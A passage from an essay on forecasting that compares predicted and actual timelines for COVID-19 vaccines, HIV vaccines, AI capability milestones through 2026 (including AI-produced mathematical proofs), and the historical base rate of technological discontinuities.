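American regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December 2020, and the country had distributed enough doses for 25 million people by early February. The panel kept moving its expected date earlier, whereas the expected date of fusion power had kept moving later.

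Other forecasters were also too pessimistic. Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2022), in *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*, surveyed 28 vaccine experts around the end of June 2020. The experts' median guess was that the North American public would have a vaccine in September or October 2021, but every adult in the United States was eligible by 19 April of that year. In mid-July 2020, a prediction market run by the French company Hypermind gave slightly less than a one-in-three chance of American approval in 2020. Kahn (2020), in *Will we have a COVID-19 vaccine this year?*, preferred the market's estimate to the 80% that the asset manager Pictet had given its clients. Pictet gave the actual outcome about 2.5 times the probability that the market did, but a single event is weak evidence that Pictet was the better forecaster.

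Good Judgment's rise from 9% to 70% is a reason to suspect that the first number was too low. If forecasts are well calibrated, those that reach 70% come true 70% of the time. A 9% forecast should therefore climb that high no more than about one time in eight, or the events would happen more than 9% of the time. The UnHerd essay similarly argues that forecasters were waiting for good early trial results and for proof that the virus would keep spreading, when they should have seen that both were likely. Its author suspects that they had anchored on peacetime timelines and on experts who were trying to manage expectations.

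The worst forecast was made as late as October 2020, when *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (McDonnell, Van Exan et al., 2020) simulated the progress of the world's vaccine candidates using estimates from 16 experts. It gave less than a 2% chance that a strict regulator would approve a vaccine in 2020, not counting emergency authorisations. On 21 December, the European Union granted a conditional marketing authorisation, which met the paper's definition of approval. The experts had started from historical averages and expected the final trial phase to take about nine months and approval another three. By October, however, two large trials were well advanced and Pfizer was publicly hoping for results within weeks.

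### Eleven months

Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. The American company Moderna gave its vaccine to a first volunteer on 16 March. On 27 July, Moderna began a trial with about 30,000 volunteers, and Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech began one with about 44,000. Half the volunteers in each trial received a placebo.

Pfizer's final analysis, in November, included 170 cases of COVID-19, 8 in the vaccinated group and 162 in the placebo group. The groups were the same size, so the vaccine prevented 1 − 8/162, or 95%, of cases. Moderna's trial had 11 cases in the vaccinated group and 185 in the placebo group, which gives 94%. Britain authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December. The United States authorised Pfizer's on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

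Forecasters underestimated how well the vaccines would work even more than how soon they would arrive. In August, McAndrew's panel gave a median guess of 50% for the effectiveness of a vaccine with emergency authorisation. Kane's experts gave a 40% chance that the first large trial would find no benefit.

### Where the usual ten years went

McDonnell and colleagues give average times for each stage of developing a simple vaccine, and their experts' estimates of the most likely times for a COVID-19 vaccine. The usual approval time below comes from Thompson.

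| Stage | Usual time | Experts' estimate | Moderna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 3.3 years | 6 months | 2 months |
| Phase 1 | 1.6 years | 4 months | 2½ months until phase 2 began |
| Phase 2 | 2.2 years | 5 months | 2 months until phase 3 began |
| Phase 3 | 2.3 years | 9 months | 4 months |
| Approval | about 1 year | 3 months | under 3 weeks |

Much of the time it usually takes to develop a vaccine is spent waiting. Developers raise money for a trial, run it, study the results, then seek permission and money for the next one. Science News' *How COVID-19 vaccines were made so quickly without cutting corners* attributes the speed of COVID-19 vaccine development mainly to reducing this waiting time, and companies still ran the safety tests. Moderna started phase 2 before phase 1 had finished, and Pfizer combined phases 2 and 3 in a single trial.

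A vaccine factory usually takes about five years to build, so companies prepared theirs during the trials. They don't normally do this, because they lose more money if the vaccine fails, but in 2020 governments took over much of the risk. The United States agreed in July to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion if regulators authorised the vaccine. It had already offered Moderna up to $483 million. Bill Gates said his foundation would pay for factories for seven vaccines and expected to use at most two of them. The American government had hedged in the same way when it paid for both uranium and plutonium bombs.

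The pandemic's high infection rate shortened phase 3. A vaccine trial ends when enough volunteers have caught the disease, and Pfizer had planned for 164 cases. If infections had been a tenth as common, the company would have needed ten times as many volunteers or ten times as long.

*A Snapshot of the Global Race for Vaccines Targeting SARS-CoV-2* describes how interest in vaccines for SARS and MERS, two other coronavirus diseases, faded once their outbreaks ended. The lack of a human coronavirus vaccine was therefore much weaker evidence against a quick COVID-19 vaccine than it sounded. If we count each of the 17 years since the 2003 SARS outbreak as a failed attempt, Laplace's rule gives a 10% chance of a vaccine within two more years. But the MERS trials that MacPherson and colleagues found had enrolled only 101 people in total, so if we count volunteers instead of years, nearly all the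 testing was still to come.

Scientists had also solved some of the hardest problems before 2020. Both companies used messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for one of the virus's proteins, so that the body makes the protein and learns to recognise it. Researchers had spent decades learning to alter RNA so that the body tolerates it, and to deliver it in tiny droplets of fat. In 2018, American regulators had approved a drug that used such droplets. But no regulator had licensed an mRNA vaccine, so sceptics had good reason to call the method risky.

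The protein was the spike that the virus uses to enter cells. Graham and other scientists working on MERS had found that two small changes hold the spike in the shape it has before entry, which is the best target for antibodies. They could make the same changes to the new virus's spike as soon as they had its genome. Similar groundwork sped up a swine flu vaccine in 2009. Two companies took it from phase 2 to approval in just over six weeks because they only had to put a new strain into an existing product.

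The eleven months therefore leave out most of the research, while the 26 years for HPV include it. But preparation explains only part of the difference. Researchers had been seeking a vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of serious lung infections in infants, for about 50 years when Graham's group found how to stabilise its surface protein in 2013. Regulators approved the first RSV vaccine ten years later, in 2023. RSV researchers had to be especially careful because a vaccine in the 1960s had made infants sicker. Even so, the main design problem was already solved, so the ten years suggest that funding and waiting take up much of a normal timeline.

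In June 2020, *Development of a TB vaccine trial site in Africa* noted that the standard odds for vaccines came from a period of "limited government and industry involvement", so forecasters could have known this at the time.

### HIV since 1984

HIV shows the limits of this argument, because funders spent more than $800 million a year on HIV vaccine research through most of the 2010s without producing a vaccine.

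Heckler's forecast was more accurate than its reputation suggests. She predicted that a vaccine would be ready for testing, and the first American volunteers received one in 1987, only about a year late. In 2020, The Nation's *How Long Will It Take Until There’s a Vaccine?* compared her prediction with Fauci's 12 to 18 months and asked whether his optimism would prove "prescient or premature".

The main obstacle to an HIV vaccine is that people don't recover from HIV. Within days of infection, the virus copies its genes into the DNA of immune cells, where it can lie dormant. An HIV vaccine therefore has to stop the virus almost at once, whereas a COVID-19 vaccine is useful even if it only prevents illness. HIV also mutates so fast that one patient carries many variants, and sugars cover most of its surface protein. Some patients make antibodies that work against many strains, but this usually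 takes years, and the antibodies come too late to clear the infection.

| Large trial | Ended | Volunteers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDSVAX, mainly North America | 2003 | 5,400 | No protection |
| AIDSVAX, Thailand | 2003 | 2,500 | No protection |
| STEP, mainly the Americas | 2007 | 3,000 | More infections among some vaccinated men |
| RV144, Thailand | 2009 | 16,400 | 31% fewer infections |
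| HVTN 505, United States | 2013 | 2,500 | No protection |
| HVTN 702, South Africa | 2020 | 5,400 | No protection |
| Imbokodo, southern Africa | 2021 | 2,600 | 25% fewer infections, possibly by chance |
| Mosaico, Americas and Europe | 2023 | 3,900 | No protection |

RV144 raised researchers' hopes, but its result was statistically weak. In the trial, 51 people in the vaccinated group and 74 in the placebo group caught HIV, and an ineffective vaccine would produce a difference that large about one time in 25. HVTN 702 tested an adapted version of the vaccine in South Africa. When the organisers stopped the trial, 129 vaccinated volunteers had caught HIV, compared with 123 who had received a placebo.

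Since 2023 researchers have mostly gone back to small, early trials. One approach uses a series of different vaccines to train the immune system, step by step, to make antibodies against many strains. In 2025 the American government decided to stop funding two of the main research groups working on this. Drugs have been much better than vaccines at preventing infection. In a trial of lenacapavir, an injection given twice a year, none of the 2,134 women who received it caught HIV.

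After 42 years without an HIV vaccine, Laplace's rule gives a 19% chance of one in the next ten years. That is probably too high, because Pronker and colleagues estimated that an HIV candidate takes about 17 years to get from animal tests through phase 3. Perhaps 10% is reasonable.

### Could forecasters have told the two apart?

By the spring of 2020 it was clear that most people recovered from COVID-19, so the immune system could defeat the virus and a vaccine might prepare it to do so. The virus also mutated slowly, and vets already had vaccines against other coronaviruses. In April, Thompson argued that a COVID-19 vaccine should be easier to develop than an HIV vaccine because the virus mutated slowly and came from a familiar family. McDonnell's experts later rated the difficulty of a COVID-19 vaccine at 3.5 out of 10 and thought an HIV vaccine would be much harder.

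Natural recovery from a disease is a useful but unreliable sign that a vaccine is possible. People recover from measles, mumps and hepatitis A, and there are good vaccines against all three. People also recover from RSV, but by 2020 researchers had spent half a century failing to develop a vaccine for it, and it was probably the sceptics' best comparison. Conversely, almost nobody survives rabies once symptoms appear, yet the rabies vaccine works well.

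In 1984 the evidence was less clear. At the same press conference, Heckler announced a blood test that detected antibodies to the AIDS virus. Patients were dying even though they had those antibodies, which should have made people less confident that a vaccine producing similar ones would work. Scientists also knew that viruses of this type insert themselves into a cell's DNA. But some cats recover from feline leukaemia, which a related virus causes, and a vaccine against it went on sale in 1985. Nobody yet knew how fast HIV mutates. It was reasonable to expect a candidate vaccine within a few years, but not to be confident that it would work.

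In May 2020, a forecaster might have given a 70% chance that a leading COVID-19 vaccine candidate would be in a large trial by August, a 60% chance that at least one would work, and a 60% chance of results and authorisation by December. Multiplying these gives 25%, so it was fair to think a vaccine in 2020 was unlikely. Good Judgment's question allowed three more months but required doses for 25 million people. About 20% would have been a better answer than 9%.

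## Forecasts of AI progress, 1965 to 2026

Some forecasts of AI progress have been too early and others too late. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an American economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which they still can't. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that their median answer was about 2054. The American company OpenAI solved one in September 2026.

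### Simon's twenty years

Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had written programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles. Simon extrapolated from these early successes, much as Kahneman's textbook team extrapolated from its first chapters. In 1958 he and Newell had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. By 1965, with three years left, computers still played poor chess, which should have made Simon more careful. No computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997.

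Laplace's rule would not have corrected Simon's forecast. AI researchers usually date their field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so Simon was writing after nine years without success. From that record, the waiting-time form of the rule gives a 20/30, or 67%, chance of success within the next twenty years. The rule gives high estimates when the record is this short. Starting it from a first-year chance of 2% lowers the estimate to 26%, which would have been a useful correction to a forecast that Simon stated without doubt.

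Simon's deadline passed 41 years ago. The best current measure of how close machines have come is probably the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They give AI agents real freelance projects and count how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its best public model. The index includes only projects that can be done at a computer, whereas Simon's claim also covered jobs such as plumbing and nursing.

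Experts surveyed in April and May 2026 still expected a long wait. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that outperforms most professionals at nearly all their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree by 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 25% chance that it would come by 2039. Multiplying these gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039. Laplace's rule, counting 70 years since Dartmouth, gives 13/84, or 15%. The experts' estimate was only slightly higher, even though they knew a great deal about AI that the rule leaves out.

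### Driverless cars

In 2016 Ford planned to have driverless cars carrying paying passengers in large numbers by 2021, and Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 Musk promised a million robotaxis for the following year. None of this happened, and Ford gave up its project in 2022.

The forecasters had seen cars drive themselves well for long stretches, but that was weak evidence of safety. American roads have a little more than one death for every 100 million miles driven. A coast-to-coast demonstration covers about 3,000 miles, while a car would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate of fatal crashes was below one per 100 million miles.

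Driverless taxis made 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a forecaster with an excellent record, starts from that figure and assumes it doubles every year, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027. Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because a company with a working car still has to build thousands more and win over one city after another.

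### Why AI Impacts expected no jump

Some people expected AI to advance very suddenly. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018, last revised in 2020) reviews their arguments and finds none that justifies thinking a large jump is more likely than the "extremely low base rate for all technologies", but it treats the question as open.

One of these arguments is that AI could help improve AI, making each step faster than the last. AI Impacts replied that such feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else. Another is that intelligence might depend on a single simple idea, so whoever found it would leap ahead. But few of the many simple things people have invented caused a jump.

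A third argument is that a small improvement can be worth a lot if it crosses a threshold, as when a boat becomes just able to reach the next island. AI Impacts answered that developers who can see a large reward beyond a threshold spend more to reach it, until the cost uses up much of the gain. For example, nuclear weapons were a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram, but not obviously in explosive power per dollar.

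AI's own progress also looked smooth. On a standard list of chess ratings, AI Impacts found one jump, in 2007, equal to slightly more than five years of progress at the earlier rate. AlexNet's win in a 2012 image-recognition contest persuaded many researchers to adopt neural networks. In a separate study, AI Impacts found that the program was less than ten years ahead of the trend, though that trend was based on only two earlier contests.

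In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a program that predicts the next word of a text. People who studied discontinuities disagreed about whether it was one. Skeptics pointed out that prediction error falls at a steady, known rate as models grow, and that GPT-3's error fit this trend. Others replied that prediction error isn't what people care about in a model, and that GPT-3 might still be a jump in reasoning or in writing code.

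Even GPT-3's size is hard to classify as a jump or a continuation of the trend. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while the largest model four months earlier had 17 billion. But the largest models had grown about fiftyfold in the previous 16 months, or tenfold every nine or ten months, so GPT-3 was only about six months ahead of the trend.

The same arithmetic applies to money. One participant in the dispute imagined a government secretly spending $1 trillion on an AI project when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. That is 10,000 times as much, but the computing used in the largest projects had been growing about tenfold a year, so the secret project would be only about four years ahead. When a trend grows this fast, almost nothing can be ten years ahead of it. So even if AI Impacts is right about jumps, that gives little reason to expect slow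 change.

### How forecasters scored

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to make forecasts about AI and other subjects. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, who had the best records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to four things AI later achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
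|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results all depended on whether language models kept improving, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. If they had been independent, they would have favoured the specialists over the superforecasters by about 65 to one.

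The superforecasters' caution served them better on climate technology. Both groups overestimated its progress, but the specialists were further off, predicting that machines would capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024. The superforecasters predicted 320,000 tonnes, and the actual figure was 10,000. Across the 38 questions settled so far, the two groups did about equally well, and individuals in neither group beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The formula had an advantage because many questions were about things that change slowly. But extending a trend is also an outside view, so the AI results don't justify ignoring the past.

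Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the institute's current panel, scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and specialists had underestimated it less. In 2025, Todd forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, by the end of 2026. This was more than most of the panel expected, but AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before then.

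The panel still underestimated the pace of AI progress in the spring of 2026. The institute asked for forecasts of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete four times out of five by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.5 hours among superforecasters, 3.4 among experts and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

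AI revenue also grew faster than superforecasters expected. They thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion a year in July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by December may turn out too high.

Some recent forecasts were too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, lists four misses among the five forecasts it has settled. They include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and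 Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site collects the most publicized predictions, so its failure rate is a poor guide to forecasts in general. Todd gives a more useful estimate, that what company leaders said would happen in six months generally took between six and eighteen.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated a rise from 10% to 12% on a test as equivalent to a rise from 2% to 4%, when on a steady exponential curve the equivalent rise is from 10% to 20%.

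### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematics gives the sharpest test of these forecasts, because the record is long and a proof is either right or wrong. Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, took conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, statements that mathematicians believed but had not proved, and recorded when somebody posed each one and when somebody settled it. The share still open fell by half about every 117 years. If p is the chance of settling a conjecture in any one year, then

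(1 − p)^117 = 1/2,

which makes p about 0.59%, or one in 170. The sample has a selection effect, which Bergal acknowledges. People may remember an old conjecture better if somebody solved it, which would make p too high, and they may also remember the hardest ones best, which would make it too low.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. That record implies a rate of 0.59% a year for each problem, and a 16% chance that somebody would solve at least one of the other six within five years. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2030. The median answer was about 20% among both experts and superforecasters, close to what the record implied for mathematicians working without AI. The low forecasts were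 partly justified, because the Clay institute waits two years after publication before it accepts a proof, so only proofs published by 2028 could count.

Mayland said 40%. He started with much the same base rate as others but gave more weight to a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases, about twenty months after that remark.

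On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a large batch of results, 372 by Aaronson's count in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which dates from 2002 and implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is hopelessly slow. That month OpenAI also published a faster method of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. It lowered the best known exponent, which measures how quickly the work grows as the tables get larger, to 9/4. In November the company proved that no method can have a smaller exponent. Many researchers had expected the true value to be 2, as Andreas Maier notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

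On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, and these points govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, after several independent programs had checked it.

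At the old rate, the chance of solving two or more of the six Millennium problems in a single year was about 1 in 1,900. Settling 372 conjectures in a year at that rate would have required about 63,000 open ones. Not all of OpenAI's results were famous conjectures, but the old rate, which described how fast a few thousand specialists could work, had clearly stopped applying. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta report according to which most of the October results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge guided Claude for months.

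### Could anyone have seen it coming?

The December 2024 survey was a poor forecast, though less absurd than it looks now. When FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of its problems. A researcher could reasonably have expected AI to take ten years to solve a Millennium problem, but the survey's median of thirty years was too long given how fast AI was already improving.

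The evidence became much better over the next year and a half. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. At first it helped with Paul Erdős's open problems mostly by doing a better literature search, but Scientific American reported that it had produced at least two original proofs with little human input. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) reported that AI models had solved more than half of First Proof, a set of research-level problems. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had settled a fairly well-known Erdős conjecture about distances between points.

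Even so, few people expected the Riemann hypothesis to be resolved that autumn. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. That figure is more defensible than it sounds, because at the old rate the chance of solving one of the remaining five in three months was below 1%. The forecasters had raised it more than tenfold, and one miss at 10% is weak evidence against them.

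The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that someone at dinner asked him, the night before the announcement, whether an AI proof was still several years away. He advised against being sure. AI had already shown that the zeros lie at most 3/8 from the line where Riemann expected them, a limit that mathematicians had until then been unable to bring below 1/2.

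### Jumps in mathematics, a trend in AI

OpenAI's faster method of matrix multiplication was a discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure. The exponent of the best known method fell from 2.81 in 1969 to 2.371 in 2024, about 0.008 a year. OpenAI's method lowered it to 2.25, which equals 15 years of progress at that rate. But nearly all the earlier improvement came before 1990, and at the pace since then the same drop would have taken about a thousand years.

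The proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and the Unique Games conjecture are harder to fit into this scheme, because a conjecture has no earlier trend to compare a proof with. Counting the Millennium problems that AI has solved doesn't fix this, because AI Impacts excludes a measure's first rise above zero. Otherwise, every new thing would count as a jump.

AI's mathematical ability, however, looks like a fast trend. Test scores can't pass 100%, so odds are a better scale than percentages. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to 40% in the 13 months to the end of 2025. The odds of solving a problem therefore rose 33-fold, from about 1:49 to 2:3, doubling about every two and a half months. Between then and September 2026 they rose another 24-fold, doubling about every two months. Three points are too few to rule out small jumps along the way, but at the 2025 pace the score would still have reached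 nearly 90% by September.

The Remote Labor Index rose at a similar pace. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and an Anthropic model scored 41.3% just over a year later, so the odds of success doubled about every two and a half months. In Anthropic's comparison, the next-best models scored about 21%, roughly half as much. At that pace, the gap equals less than four months of progress.

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of a conjecture about algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s (Aaronson 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The two proofs give different bounds. If the discovery had depended on one lucky idea, it would probably have come from only one company.

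The trend has also become steeper. On 5 November 2026 METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the change to AI helping with the research. This is the feedback loop that AI Impacts doubted in 2018. AI Impacts had observed that such a loop isn't strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only slightly faster than the last, but could look much like one to people living through it.

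Forecasters mostly failed by discounting a trend they could see. A forecaster who had extended the faster pace of 2024 would have done better than most of the panel, but would still have predicted somewhat slower progress than occurred.

### Tests and the economy

Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that we can infer much from it about jobs or economic growth. They argue that test scores and economic effects belong to different reference classes. Williams suggests that the ability used to solve the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, so models could solve the hardest problems in those subjects and still struggle to plan a wedding.

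Past forecasts give this some support. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined questions about AI that forecasters had answered since 2019, 69 of which had been settled. Forecasters had underestimated progress on tests and slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though chance could explain the overestimate. Todd found that AI had had no large effect on output or employment by October 2026, which is what he and most other forecasters had expected. Similarly, driverless taxis made up a tiny share of trips for years after the cars could drive themselves.

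The sceptics' case is weaker for AI that works through a computer. Superforecasters underestimated AI revenue, which is an economic measure, and the Remote Labor Index uses projects that clients paid people to do. An effect can also grow quickly for years before it is visible in national statistics. The $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by July equals about a third of 1% of American output. If that revenue tripled every year, it would equal 3% in two years and 9% in three.

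A sceptic also needs to say in advance what would count as evidence. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have named AI solving a Millennium problem as a sign that it was time to worry. He complains that people now deny they ever doubted such things and pick a new sign.

The share of American working hours in which people use generative AI would be a fair test. It was about 4.1% in November 2024, and the panel's median expert expected it to be 18% in 2030. By the end of 2025 it was 5.7%, above the roughly 4% that most forecasters had expected. The share grew by roughly 40% in a year, far more slowly than test scores rose, as the sceptics would predict. But if it keeps growing at that rate, it will pass 18% in 2029.

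## How often technologies jump ahead of their trends

AI has mostly followed fast but fairly smooth trends, whereas nuclear weapons came thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosives. To judge which pattern the next technology is likely to follow, a forecaster needs a base rate for jumps. AI Impacts has made the most detailed count, and the forecaster Nuño Sempere has made a rougher one from a fairer sample.

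### How AI Impacts measured jumps

AI Impacts collected about 90 suggestions of sudden progress, partly by offering a bounty for them. For each suggestion, the researchers looked for quantities that the development should have affected and that had a usable historical record. For cotton gins, which remove the seeds from cotton, they used pounds of cotton cleaned per worker per day. They found no such record for many of the suggestions, so they ended up with 38 trends.

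At each point in a record, they estimated what someone who knew only the earlier points would have expected. They normally assumed either a straight line or constant percentage growth, and used the average rate since the current trend began.

AI Impacts estimates that the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was 351 years ahead of the trend in crossing speeds. The fastest passenger liners averaged about 11 knots in 1841 and 26 knots in 1909, a gain of 0.22 knots a year. The flight averaged 106 knots, and at the liners' rate the extra 80 knots would have taken about 360 years. AI Impacts then subtracted the ten years that had passed since the last record. If it had assumed growth of 1.3% a year instead of a fixed yearly gain, the flight would have been only about 100 years ahead.

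Finally, they judged whether each jump was robust. By the same arithmetic, Columbus's second voyage in 1493 was 1,465 years ahead of the trend, because it was much faster than his first. But the first voyage was the only well-documented earlier crossing, and its crew had not meant to reach the Americas, so the researchers did not count the jump as robust.

### Ten jumps of more than a century

The table gives rounded estimates from AI Impacts for the ten events that caused large, robust jumps.

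| Event | Date | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 8,500 |
| Steamship Great Eastern | 1858 | Ship size | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,100 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, a German artillery piece | 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 230 |
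| Nonstop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, New York | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 130 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
| Yttrium superconductor | 1987 | Highest critical temperature | 140 |

The size of some of these jumps depends heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But British warships had been growing along a steeper curve, one that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early.

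Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. These jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, or one every thousand years. Yet they accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend.

Jumps this rare can still matter because each one equals many years of ordinary progress. Suppose a quantity rises by one unit a year and, once in a thousand years, jumps by 160 units. Jumps then happen in 0.1% of years but account for 14% of the total gain (160 of every 1,160 units). In practice, most trends had no such jump, but in those that did, jumps accounted for 38% of the progress on average.

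All these figures are probably too high for technologies in general, because the researchers picked trends they expected to contain jumps. AI Impacts says the 32% is at best an upper bound.

The yearly rate also depends on how it is averaged. If one trend has a single jump in 100 years and another has none in 9,900 years, averaging their rates of 1% and zero gives 0.5% a year, while pooling the years gives one jump in 10,000, or 0.01%. AI Impacts got its 0.1% by averaging the separate rates. Pooling the years instead gives only about 0.02%, even counting smaller jumps, but several of the records begin with thousands of years of poor data.

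Jumps were also much more common in what Grace classes as product features, such as a ship's size, than in other measures. The 16 trends in features had an average of 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. None of the six trends in how well a product did its main job had a large jump. One determined engineer with enough money can build an enormous ship, as Isambard Kingdom Brunel did with the Great Eastern, but the ship never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, but they were small and too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

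### Sempere's fifty technologies

Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, to get a sample that hadn't been chosen for its jumps. After reading briefly about each, Sempere judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the 50 (24%) had big jumps. Sempere guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be 4 out of 50, or roughly 10%. These are one person's quick judgements, and Sempere admits that someone interested in jumps may overcount them.

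To estimate a yearly rate, Sempere excluded printing, which came centuries before the other big jumps, and measured how long each of the remaining eleven technologies took to jump. He counted from 1750, or from when work on the technology began if that was later. The waits ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88, which suggests a rate of about 1% a year for technologies that eventually jump.

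A researcher at AI Impacts pointed out that the two counts measure different things. The 32% is the share of promising candidates that turned out to have large, robust jumps, whereas Sempere was estimating how many technologies would be promising candidates. Of the eight technologies on Sempere's list of fifty that AI Impacts had studied, Sempere had rated seven as plausible big jumps and AI Impacts had confirmed three, so a third might be slightly too low. But the researcher also noted that some entries, such as robotics, cover a whole field, which may well contain a jump somewhere even if jumps in single technologies are rare.

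Sempere replied that eight cases were too few to show that an estimate of one third was wrong. Broad and narrow entries on the list were equally likely to have a big jump, at 24% each. But the list had only a dozen big jumps, so that comparison could detect only a very large difference.

If a technology has a 0.1% chance each year of making a large, robust jump, its chance of making one within the next 20 years is about 2% (1 − 0.999²⁰). If the annual chance is 1%, the 20-year chance is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰).

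The second answer is higher because it assumes the technology is one that jumps at some point. If only one in ten technologies does, the 18% falls to 1.8%, almost the same as the first answer. A forecaster with good reason to think there is a 50% chance that the technology is of that kind would estimate 9%. For AI, Sempere used judgement to raise the estimates to a 30% chance of ever jumping and, if it is that kind of technology, a 2% chance each year, which together give about 10% over 20 years.

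The close match between 2% and 1.8% is weaker support than it looks, because AI Impacts' rate comes from trends picked for their jumps, and Sempere's guess of a third closely follows AI Impacts' 32%.

### Thresholds that produce jumps

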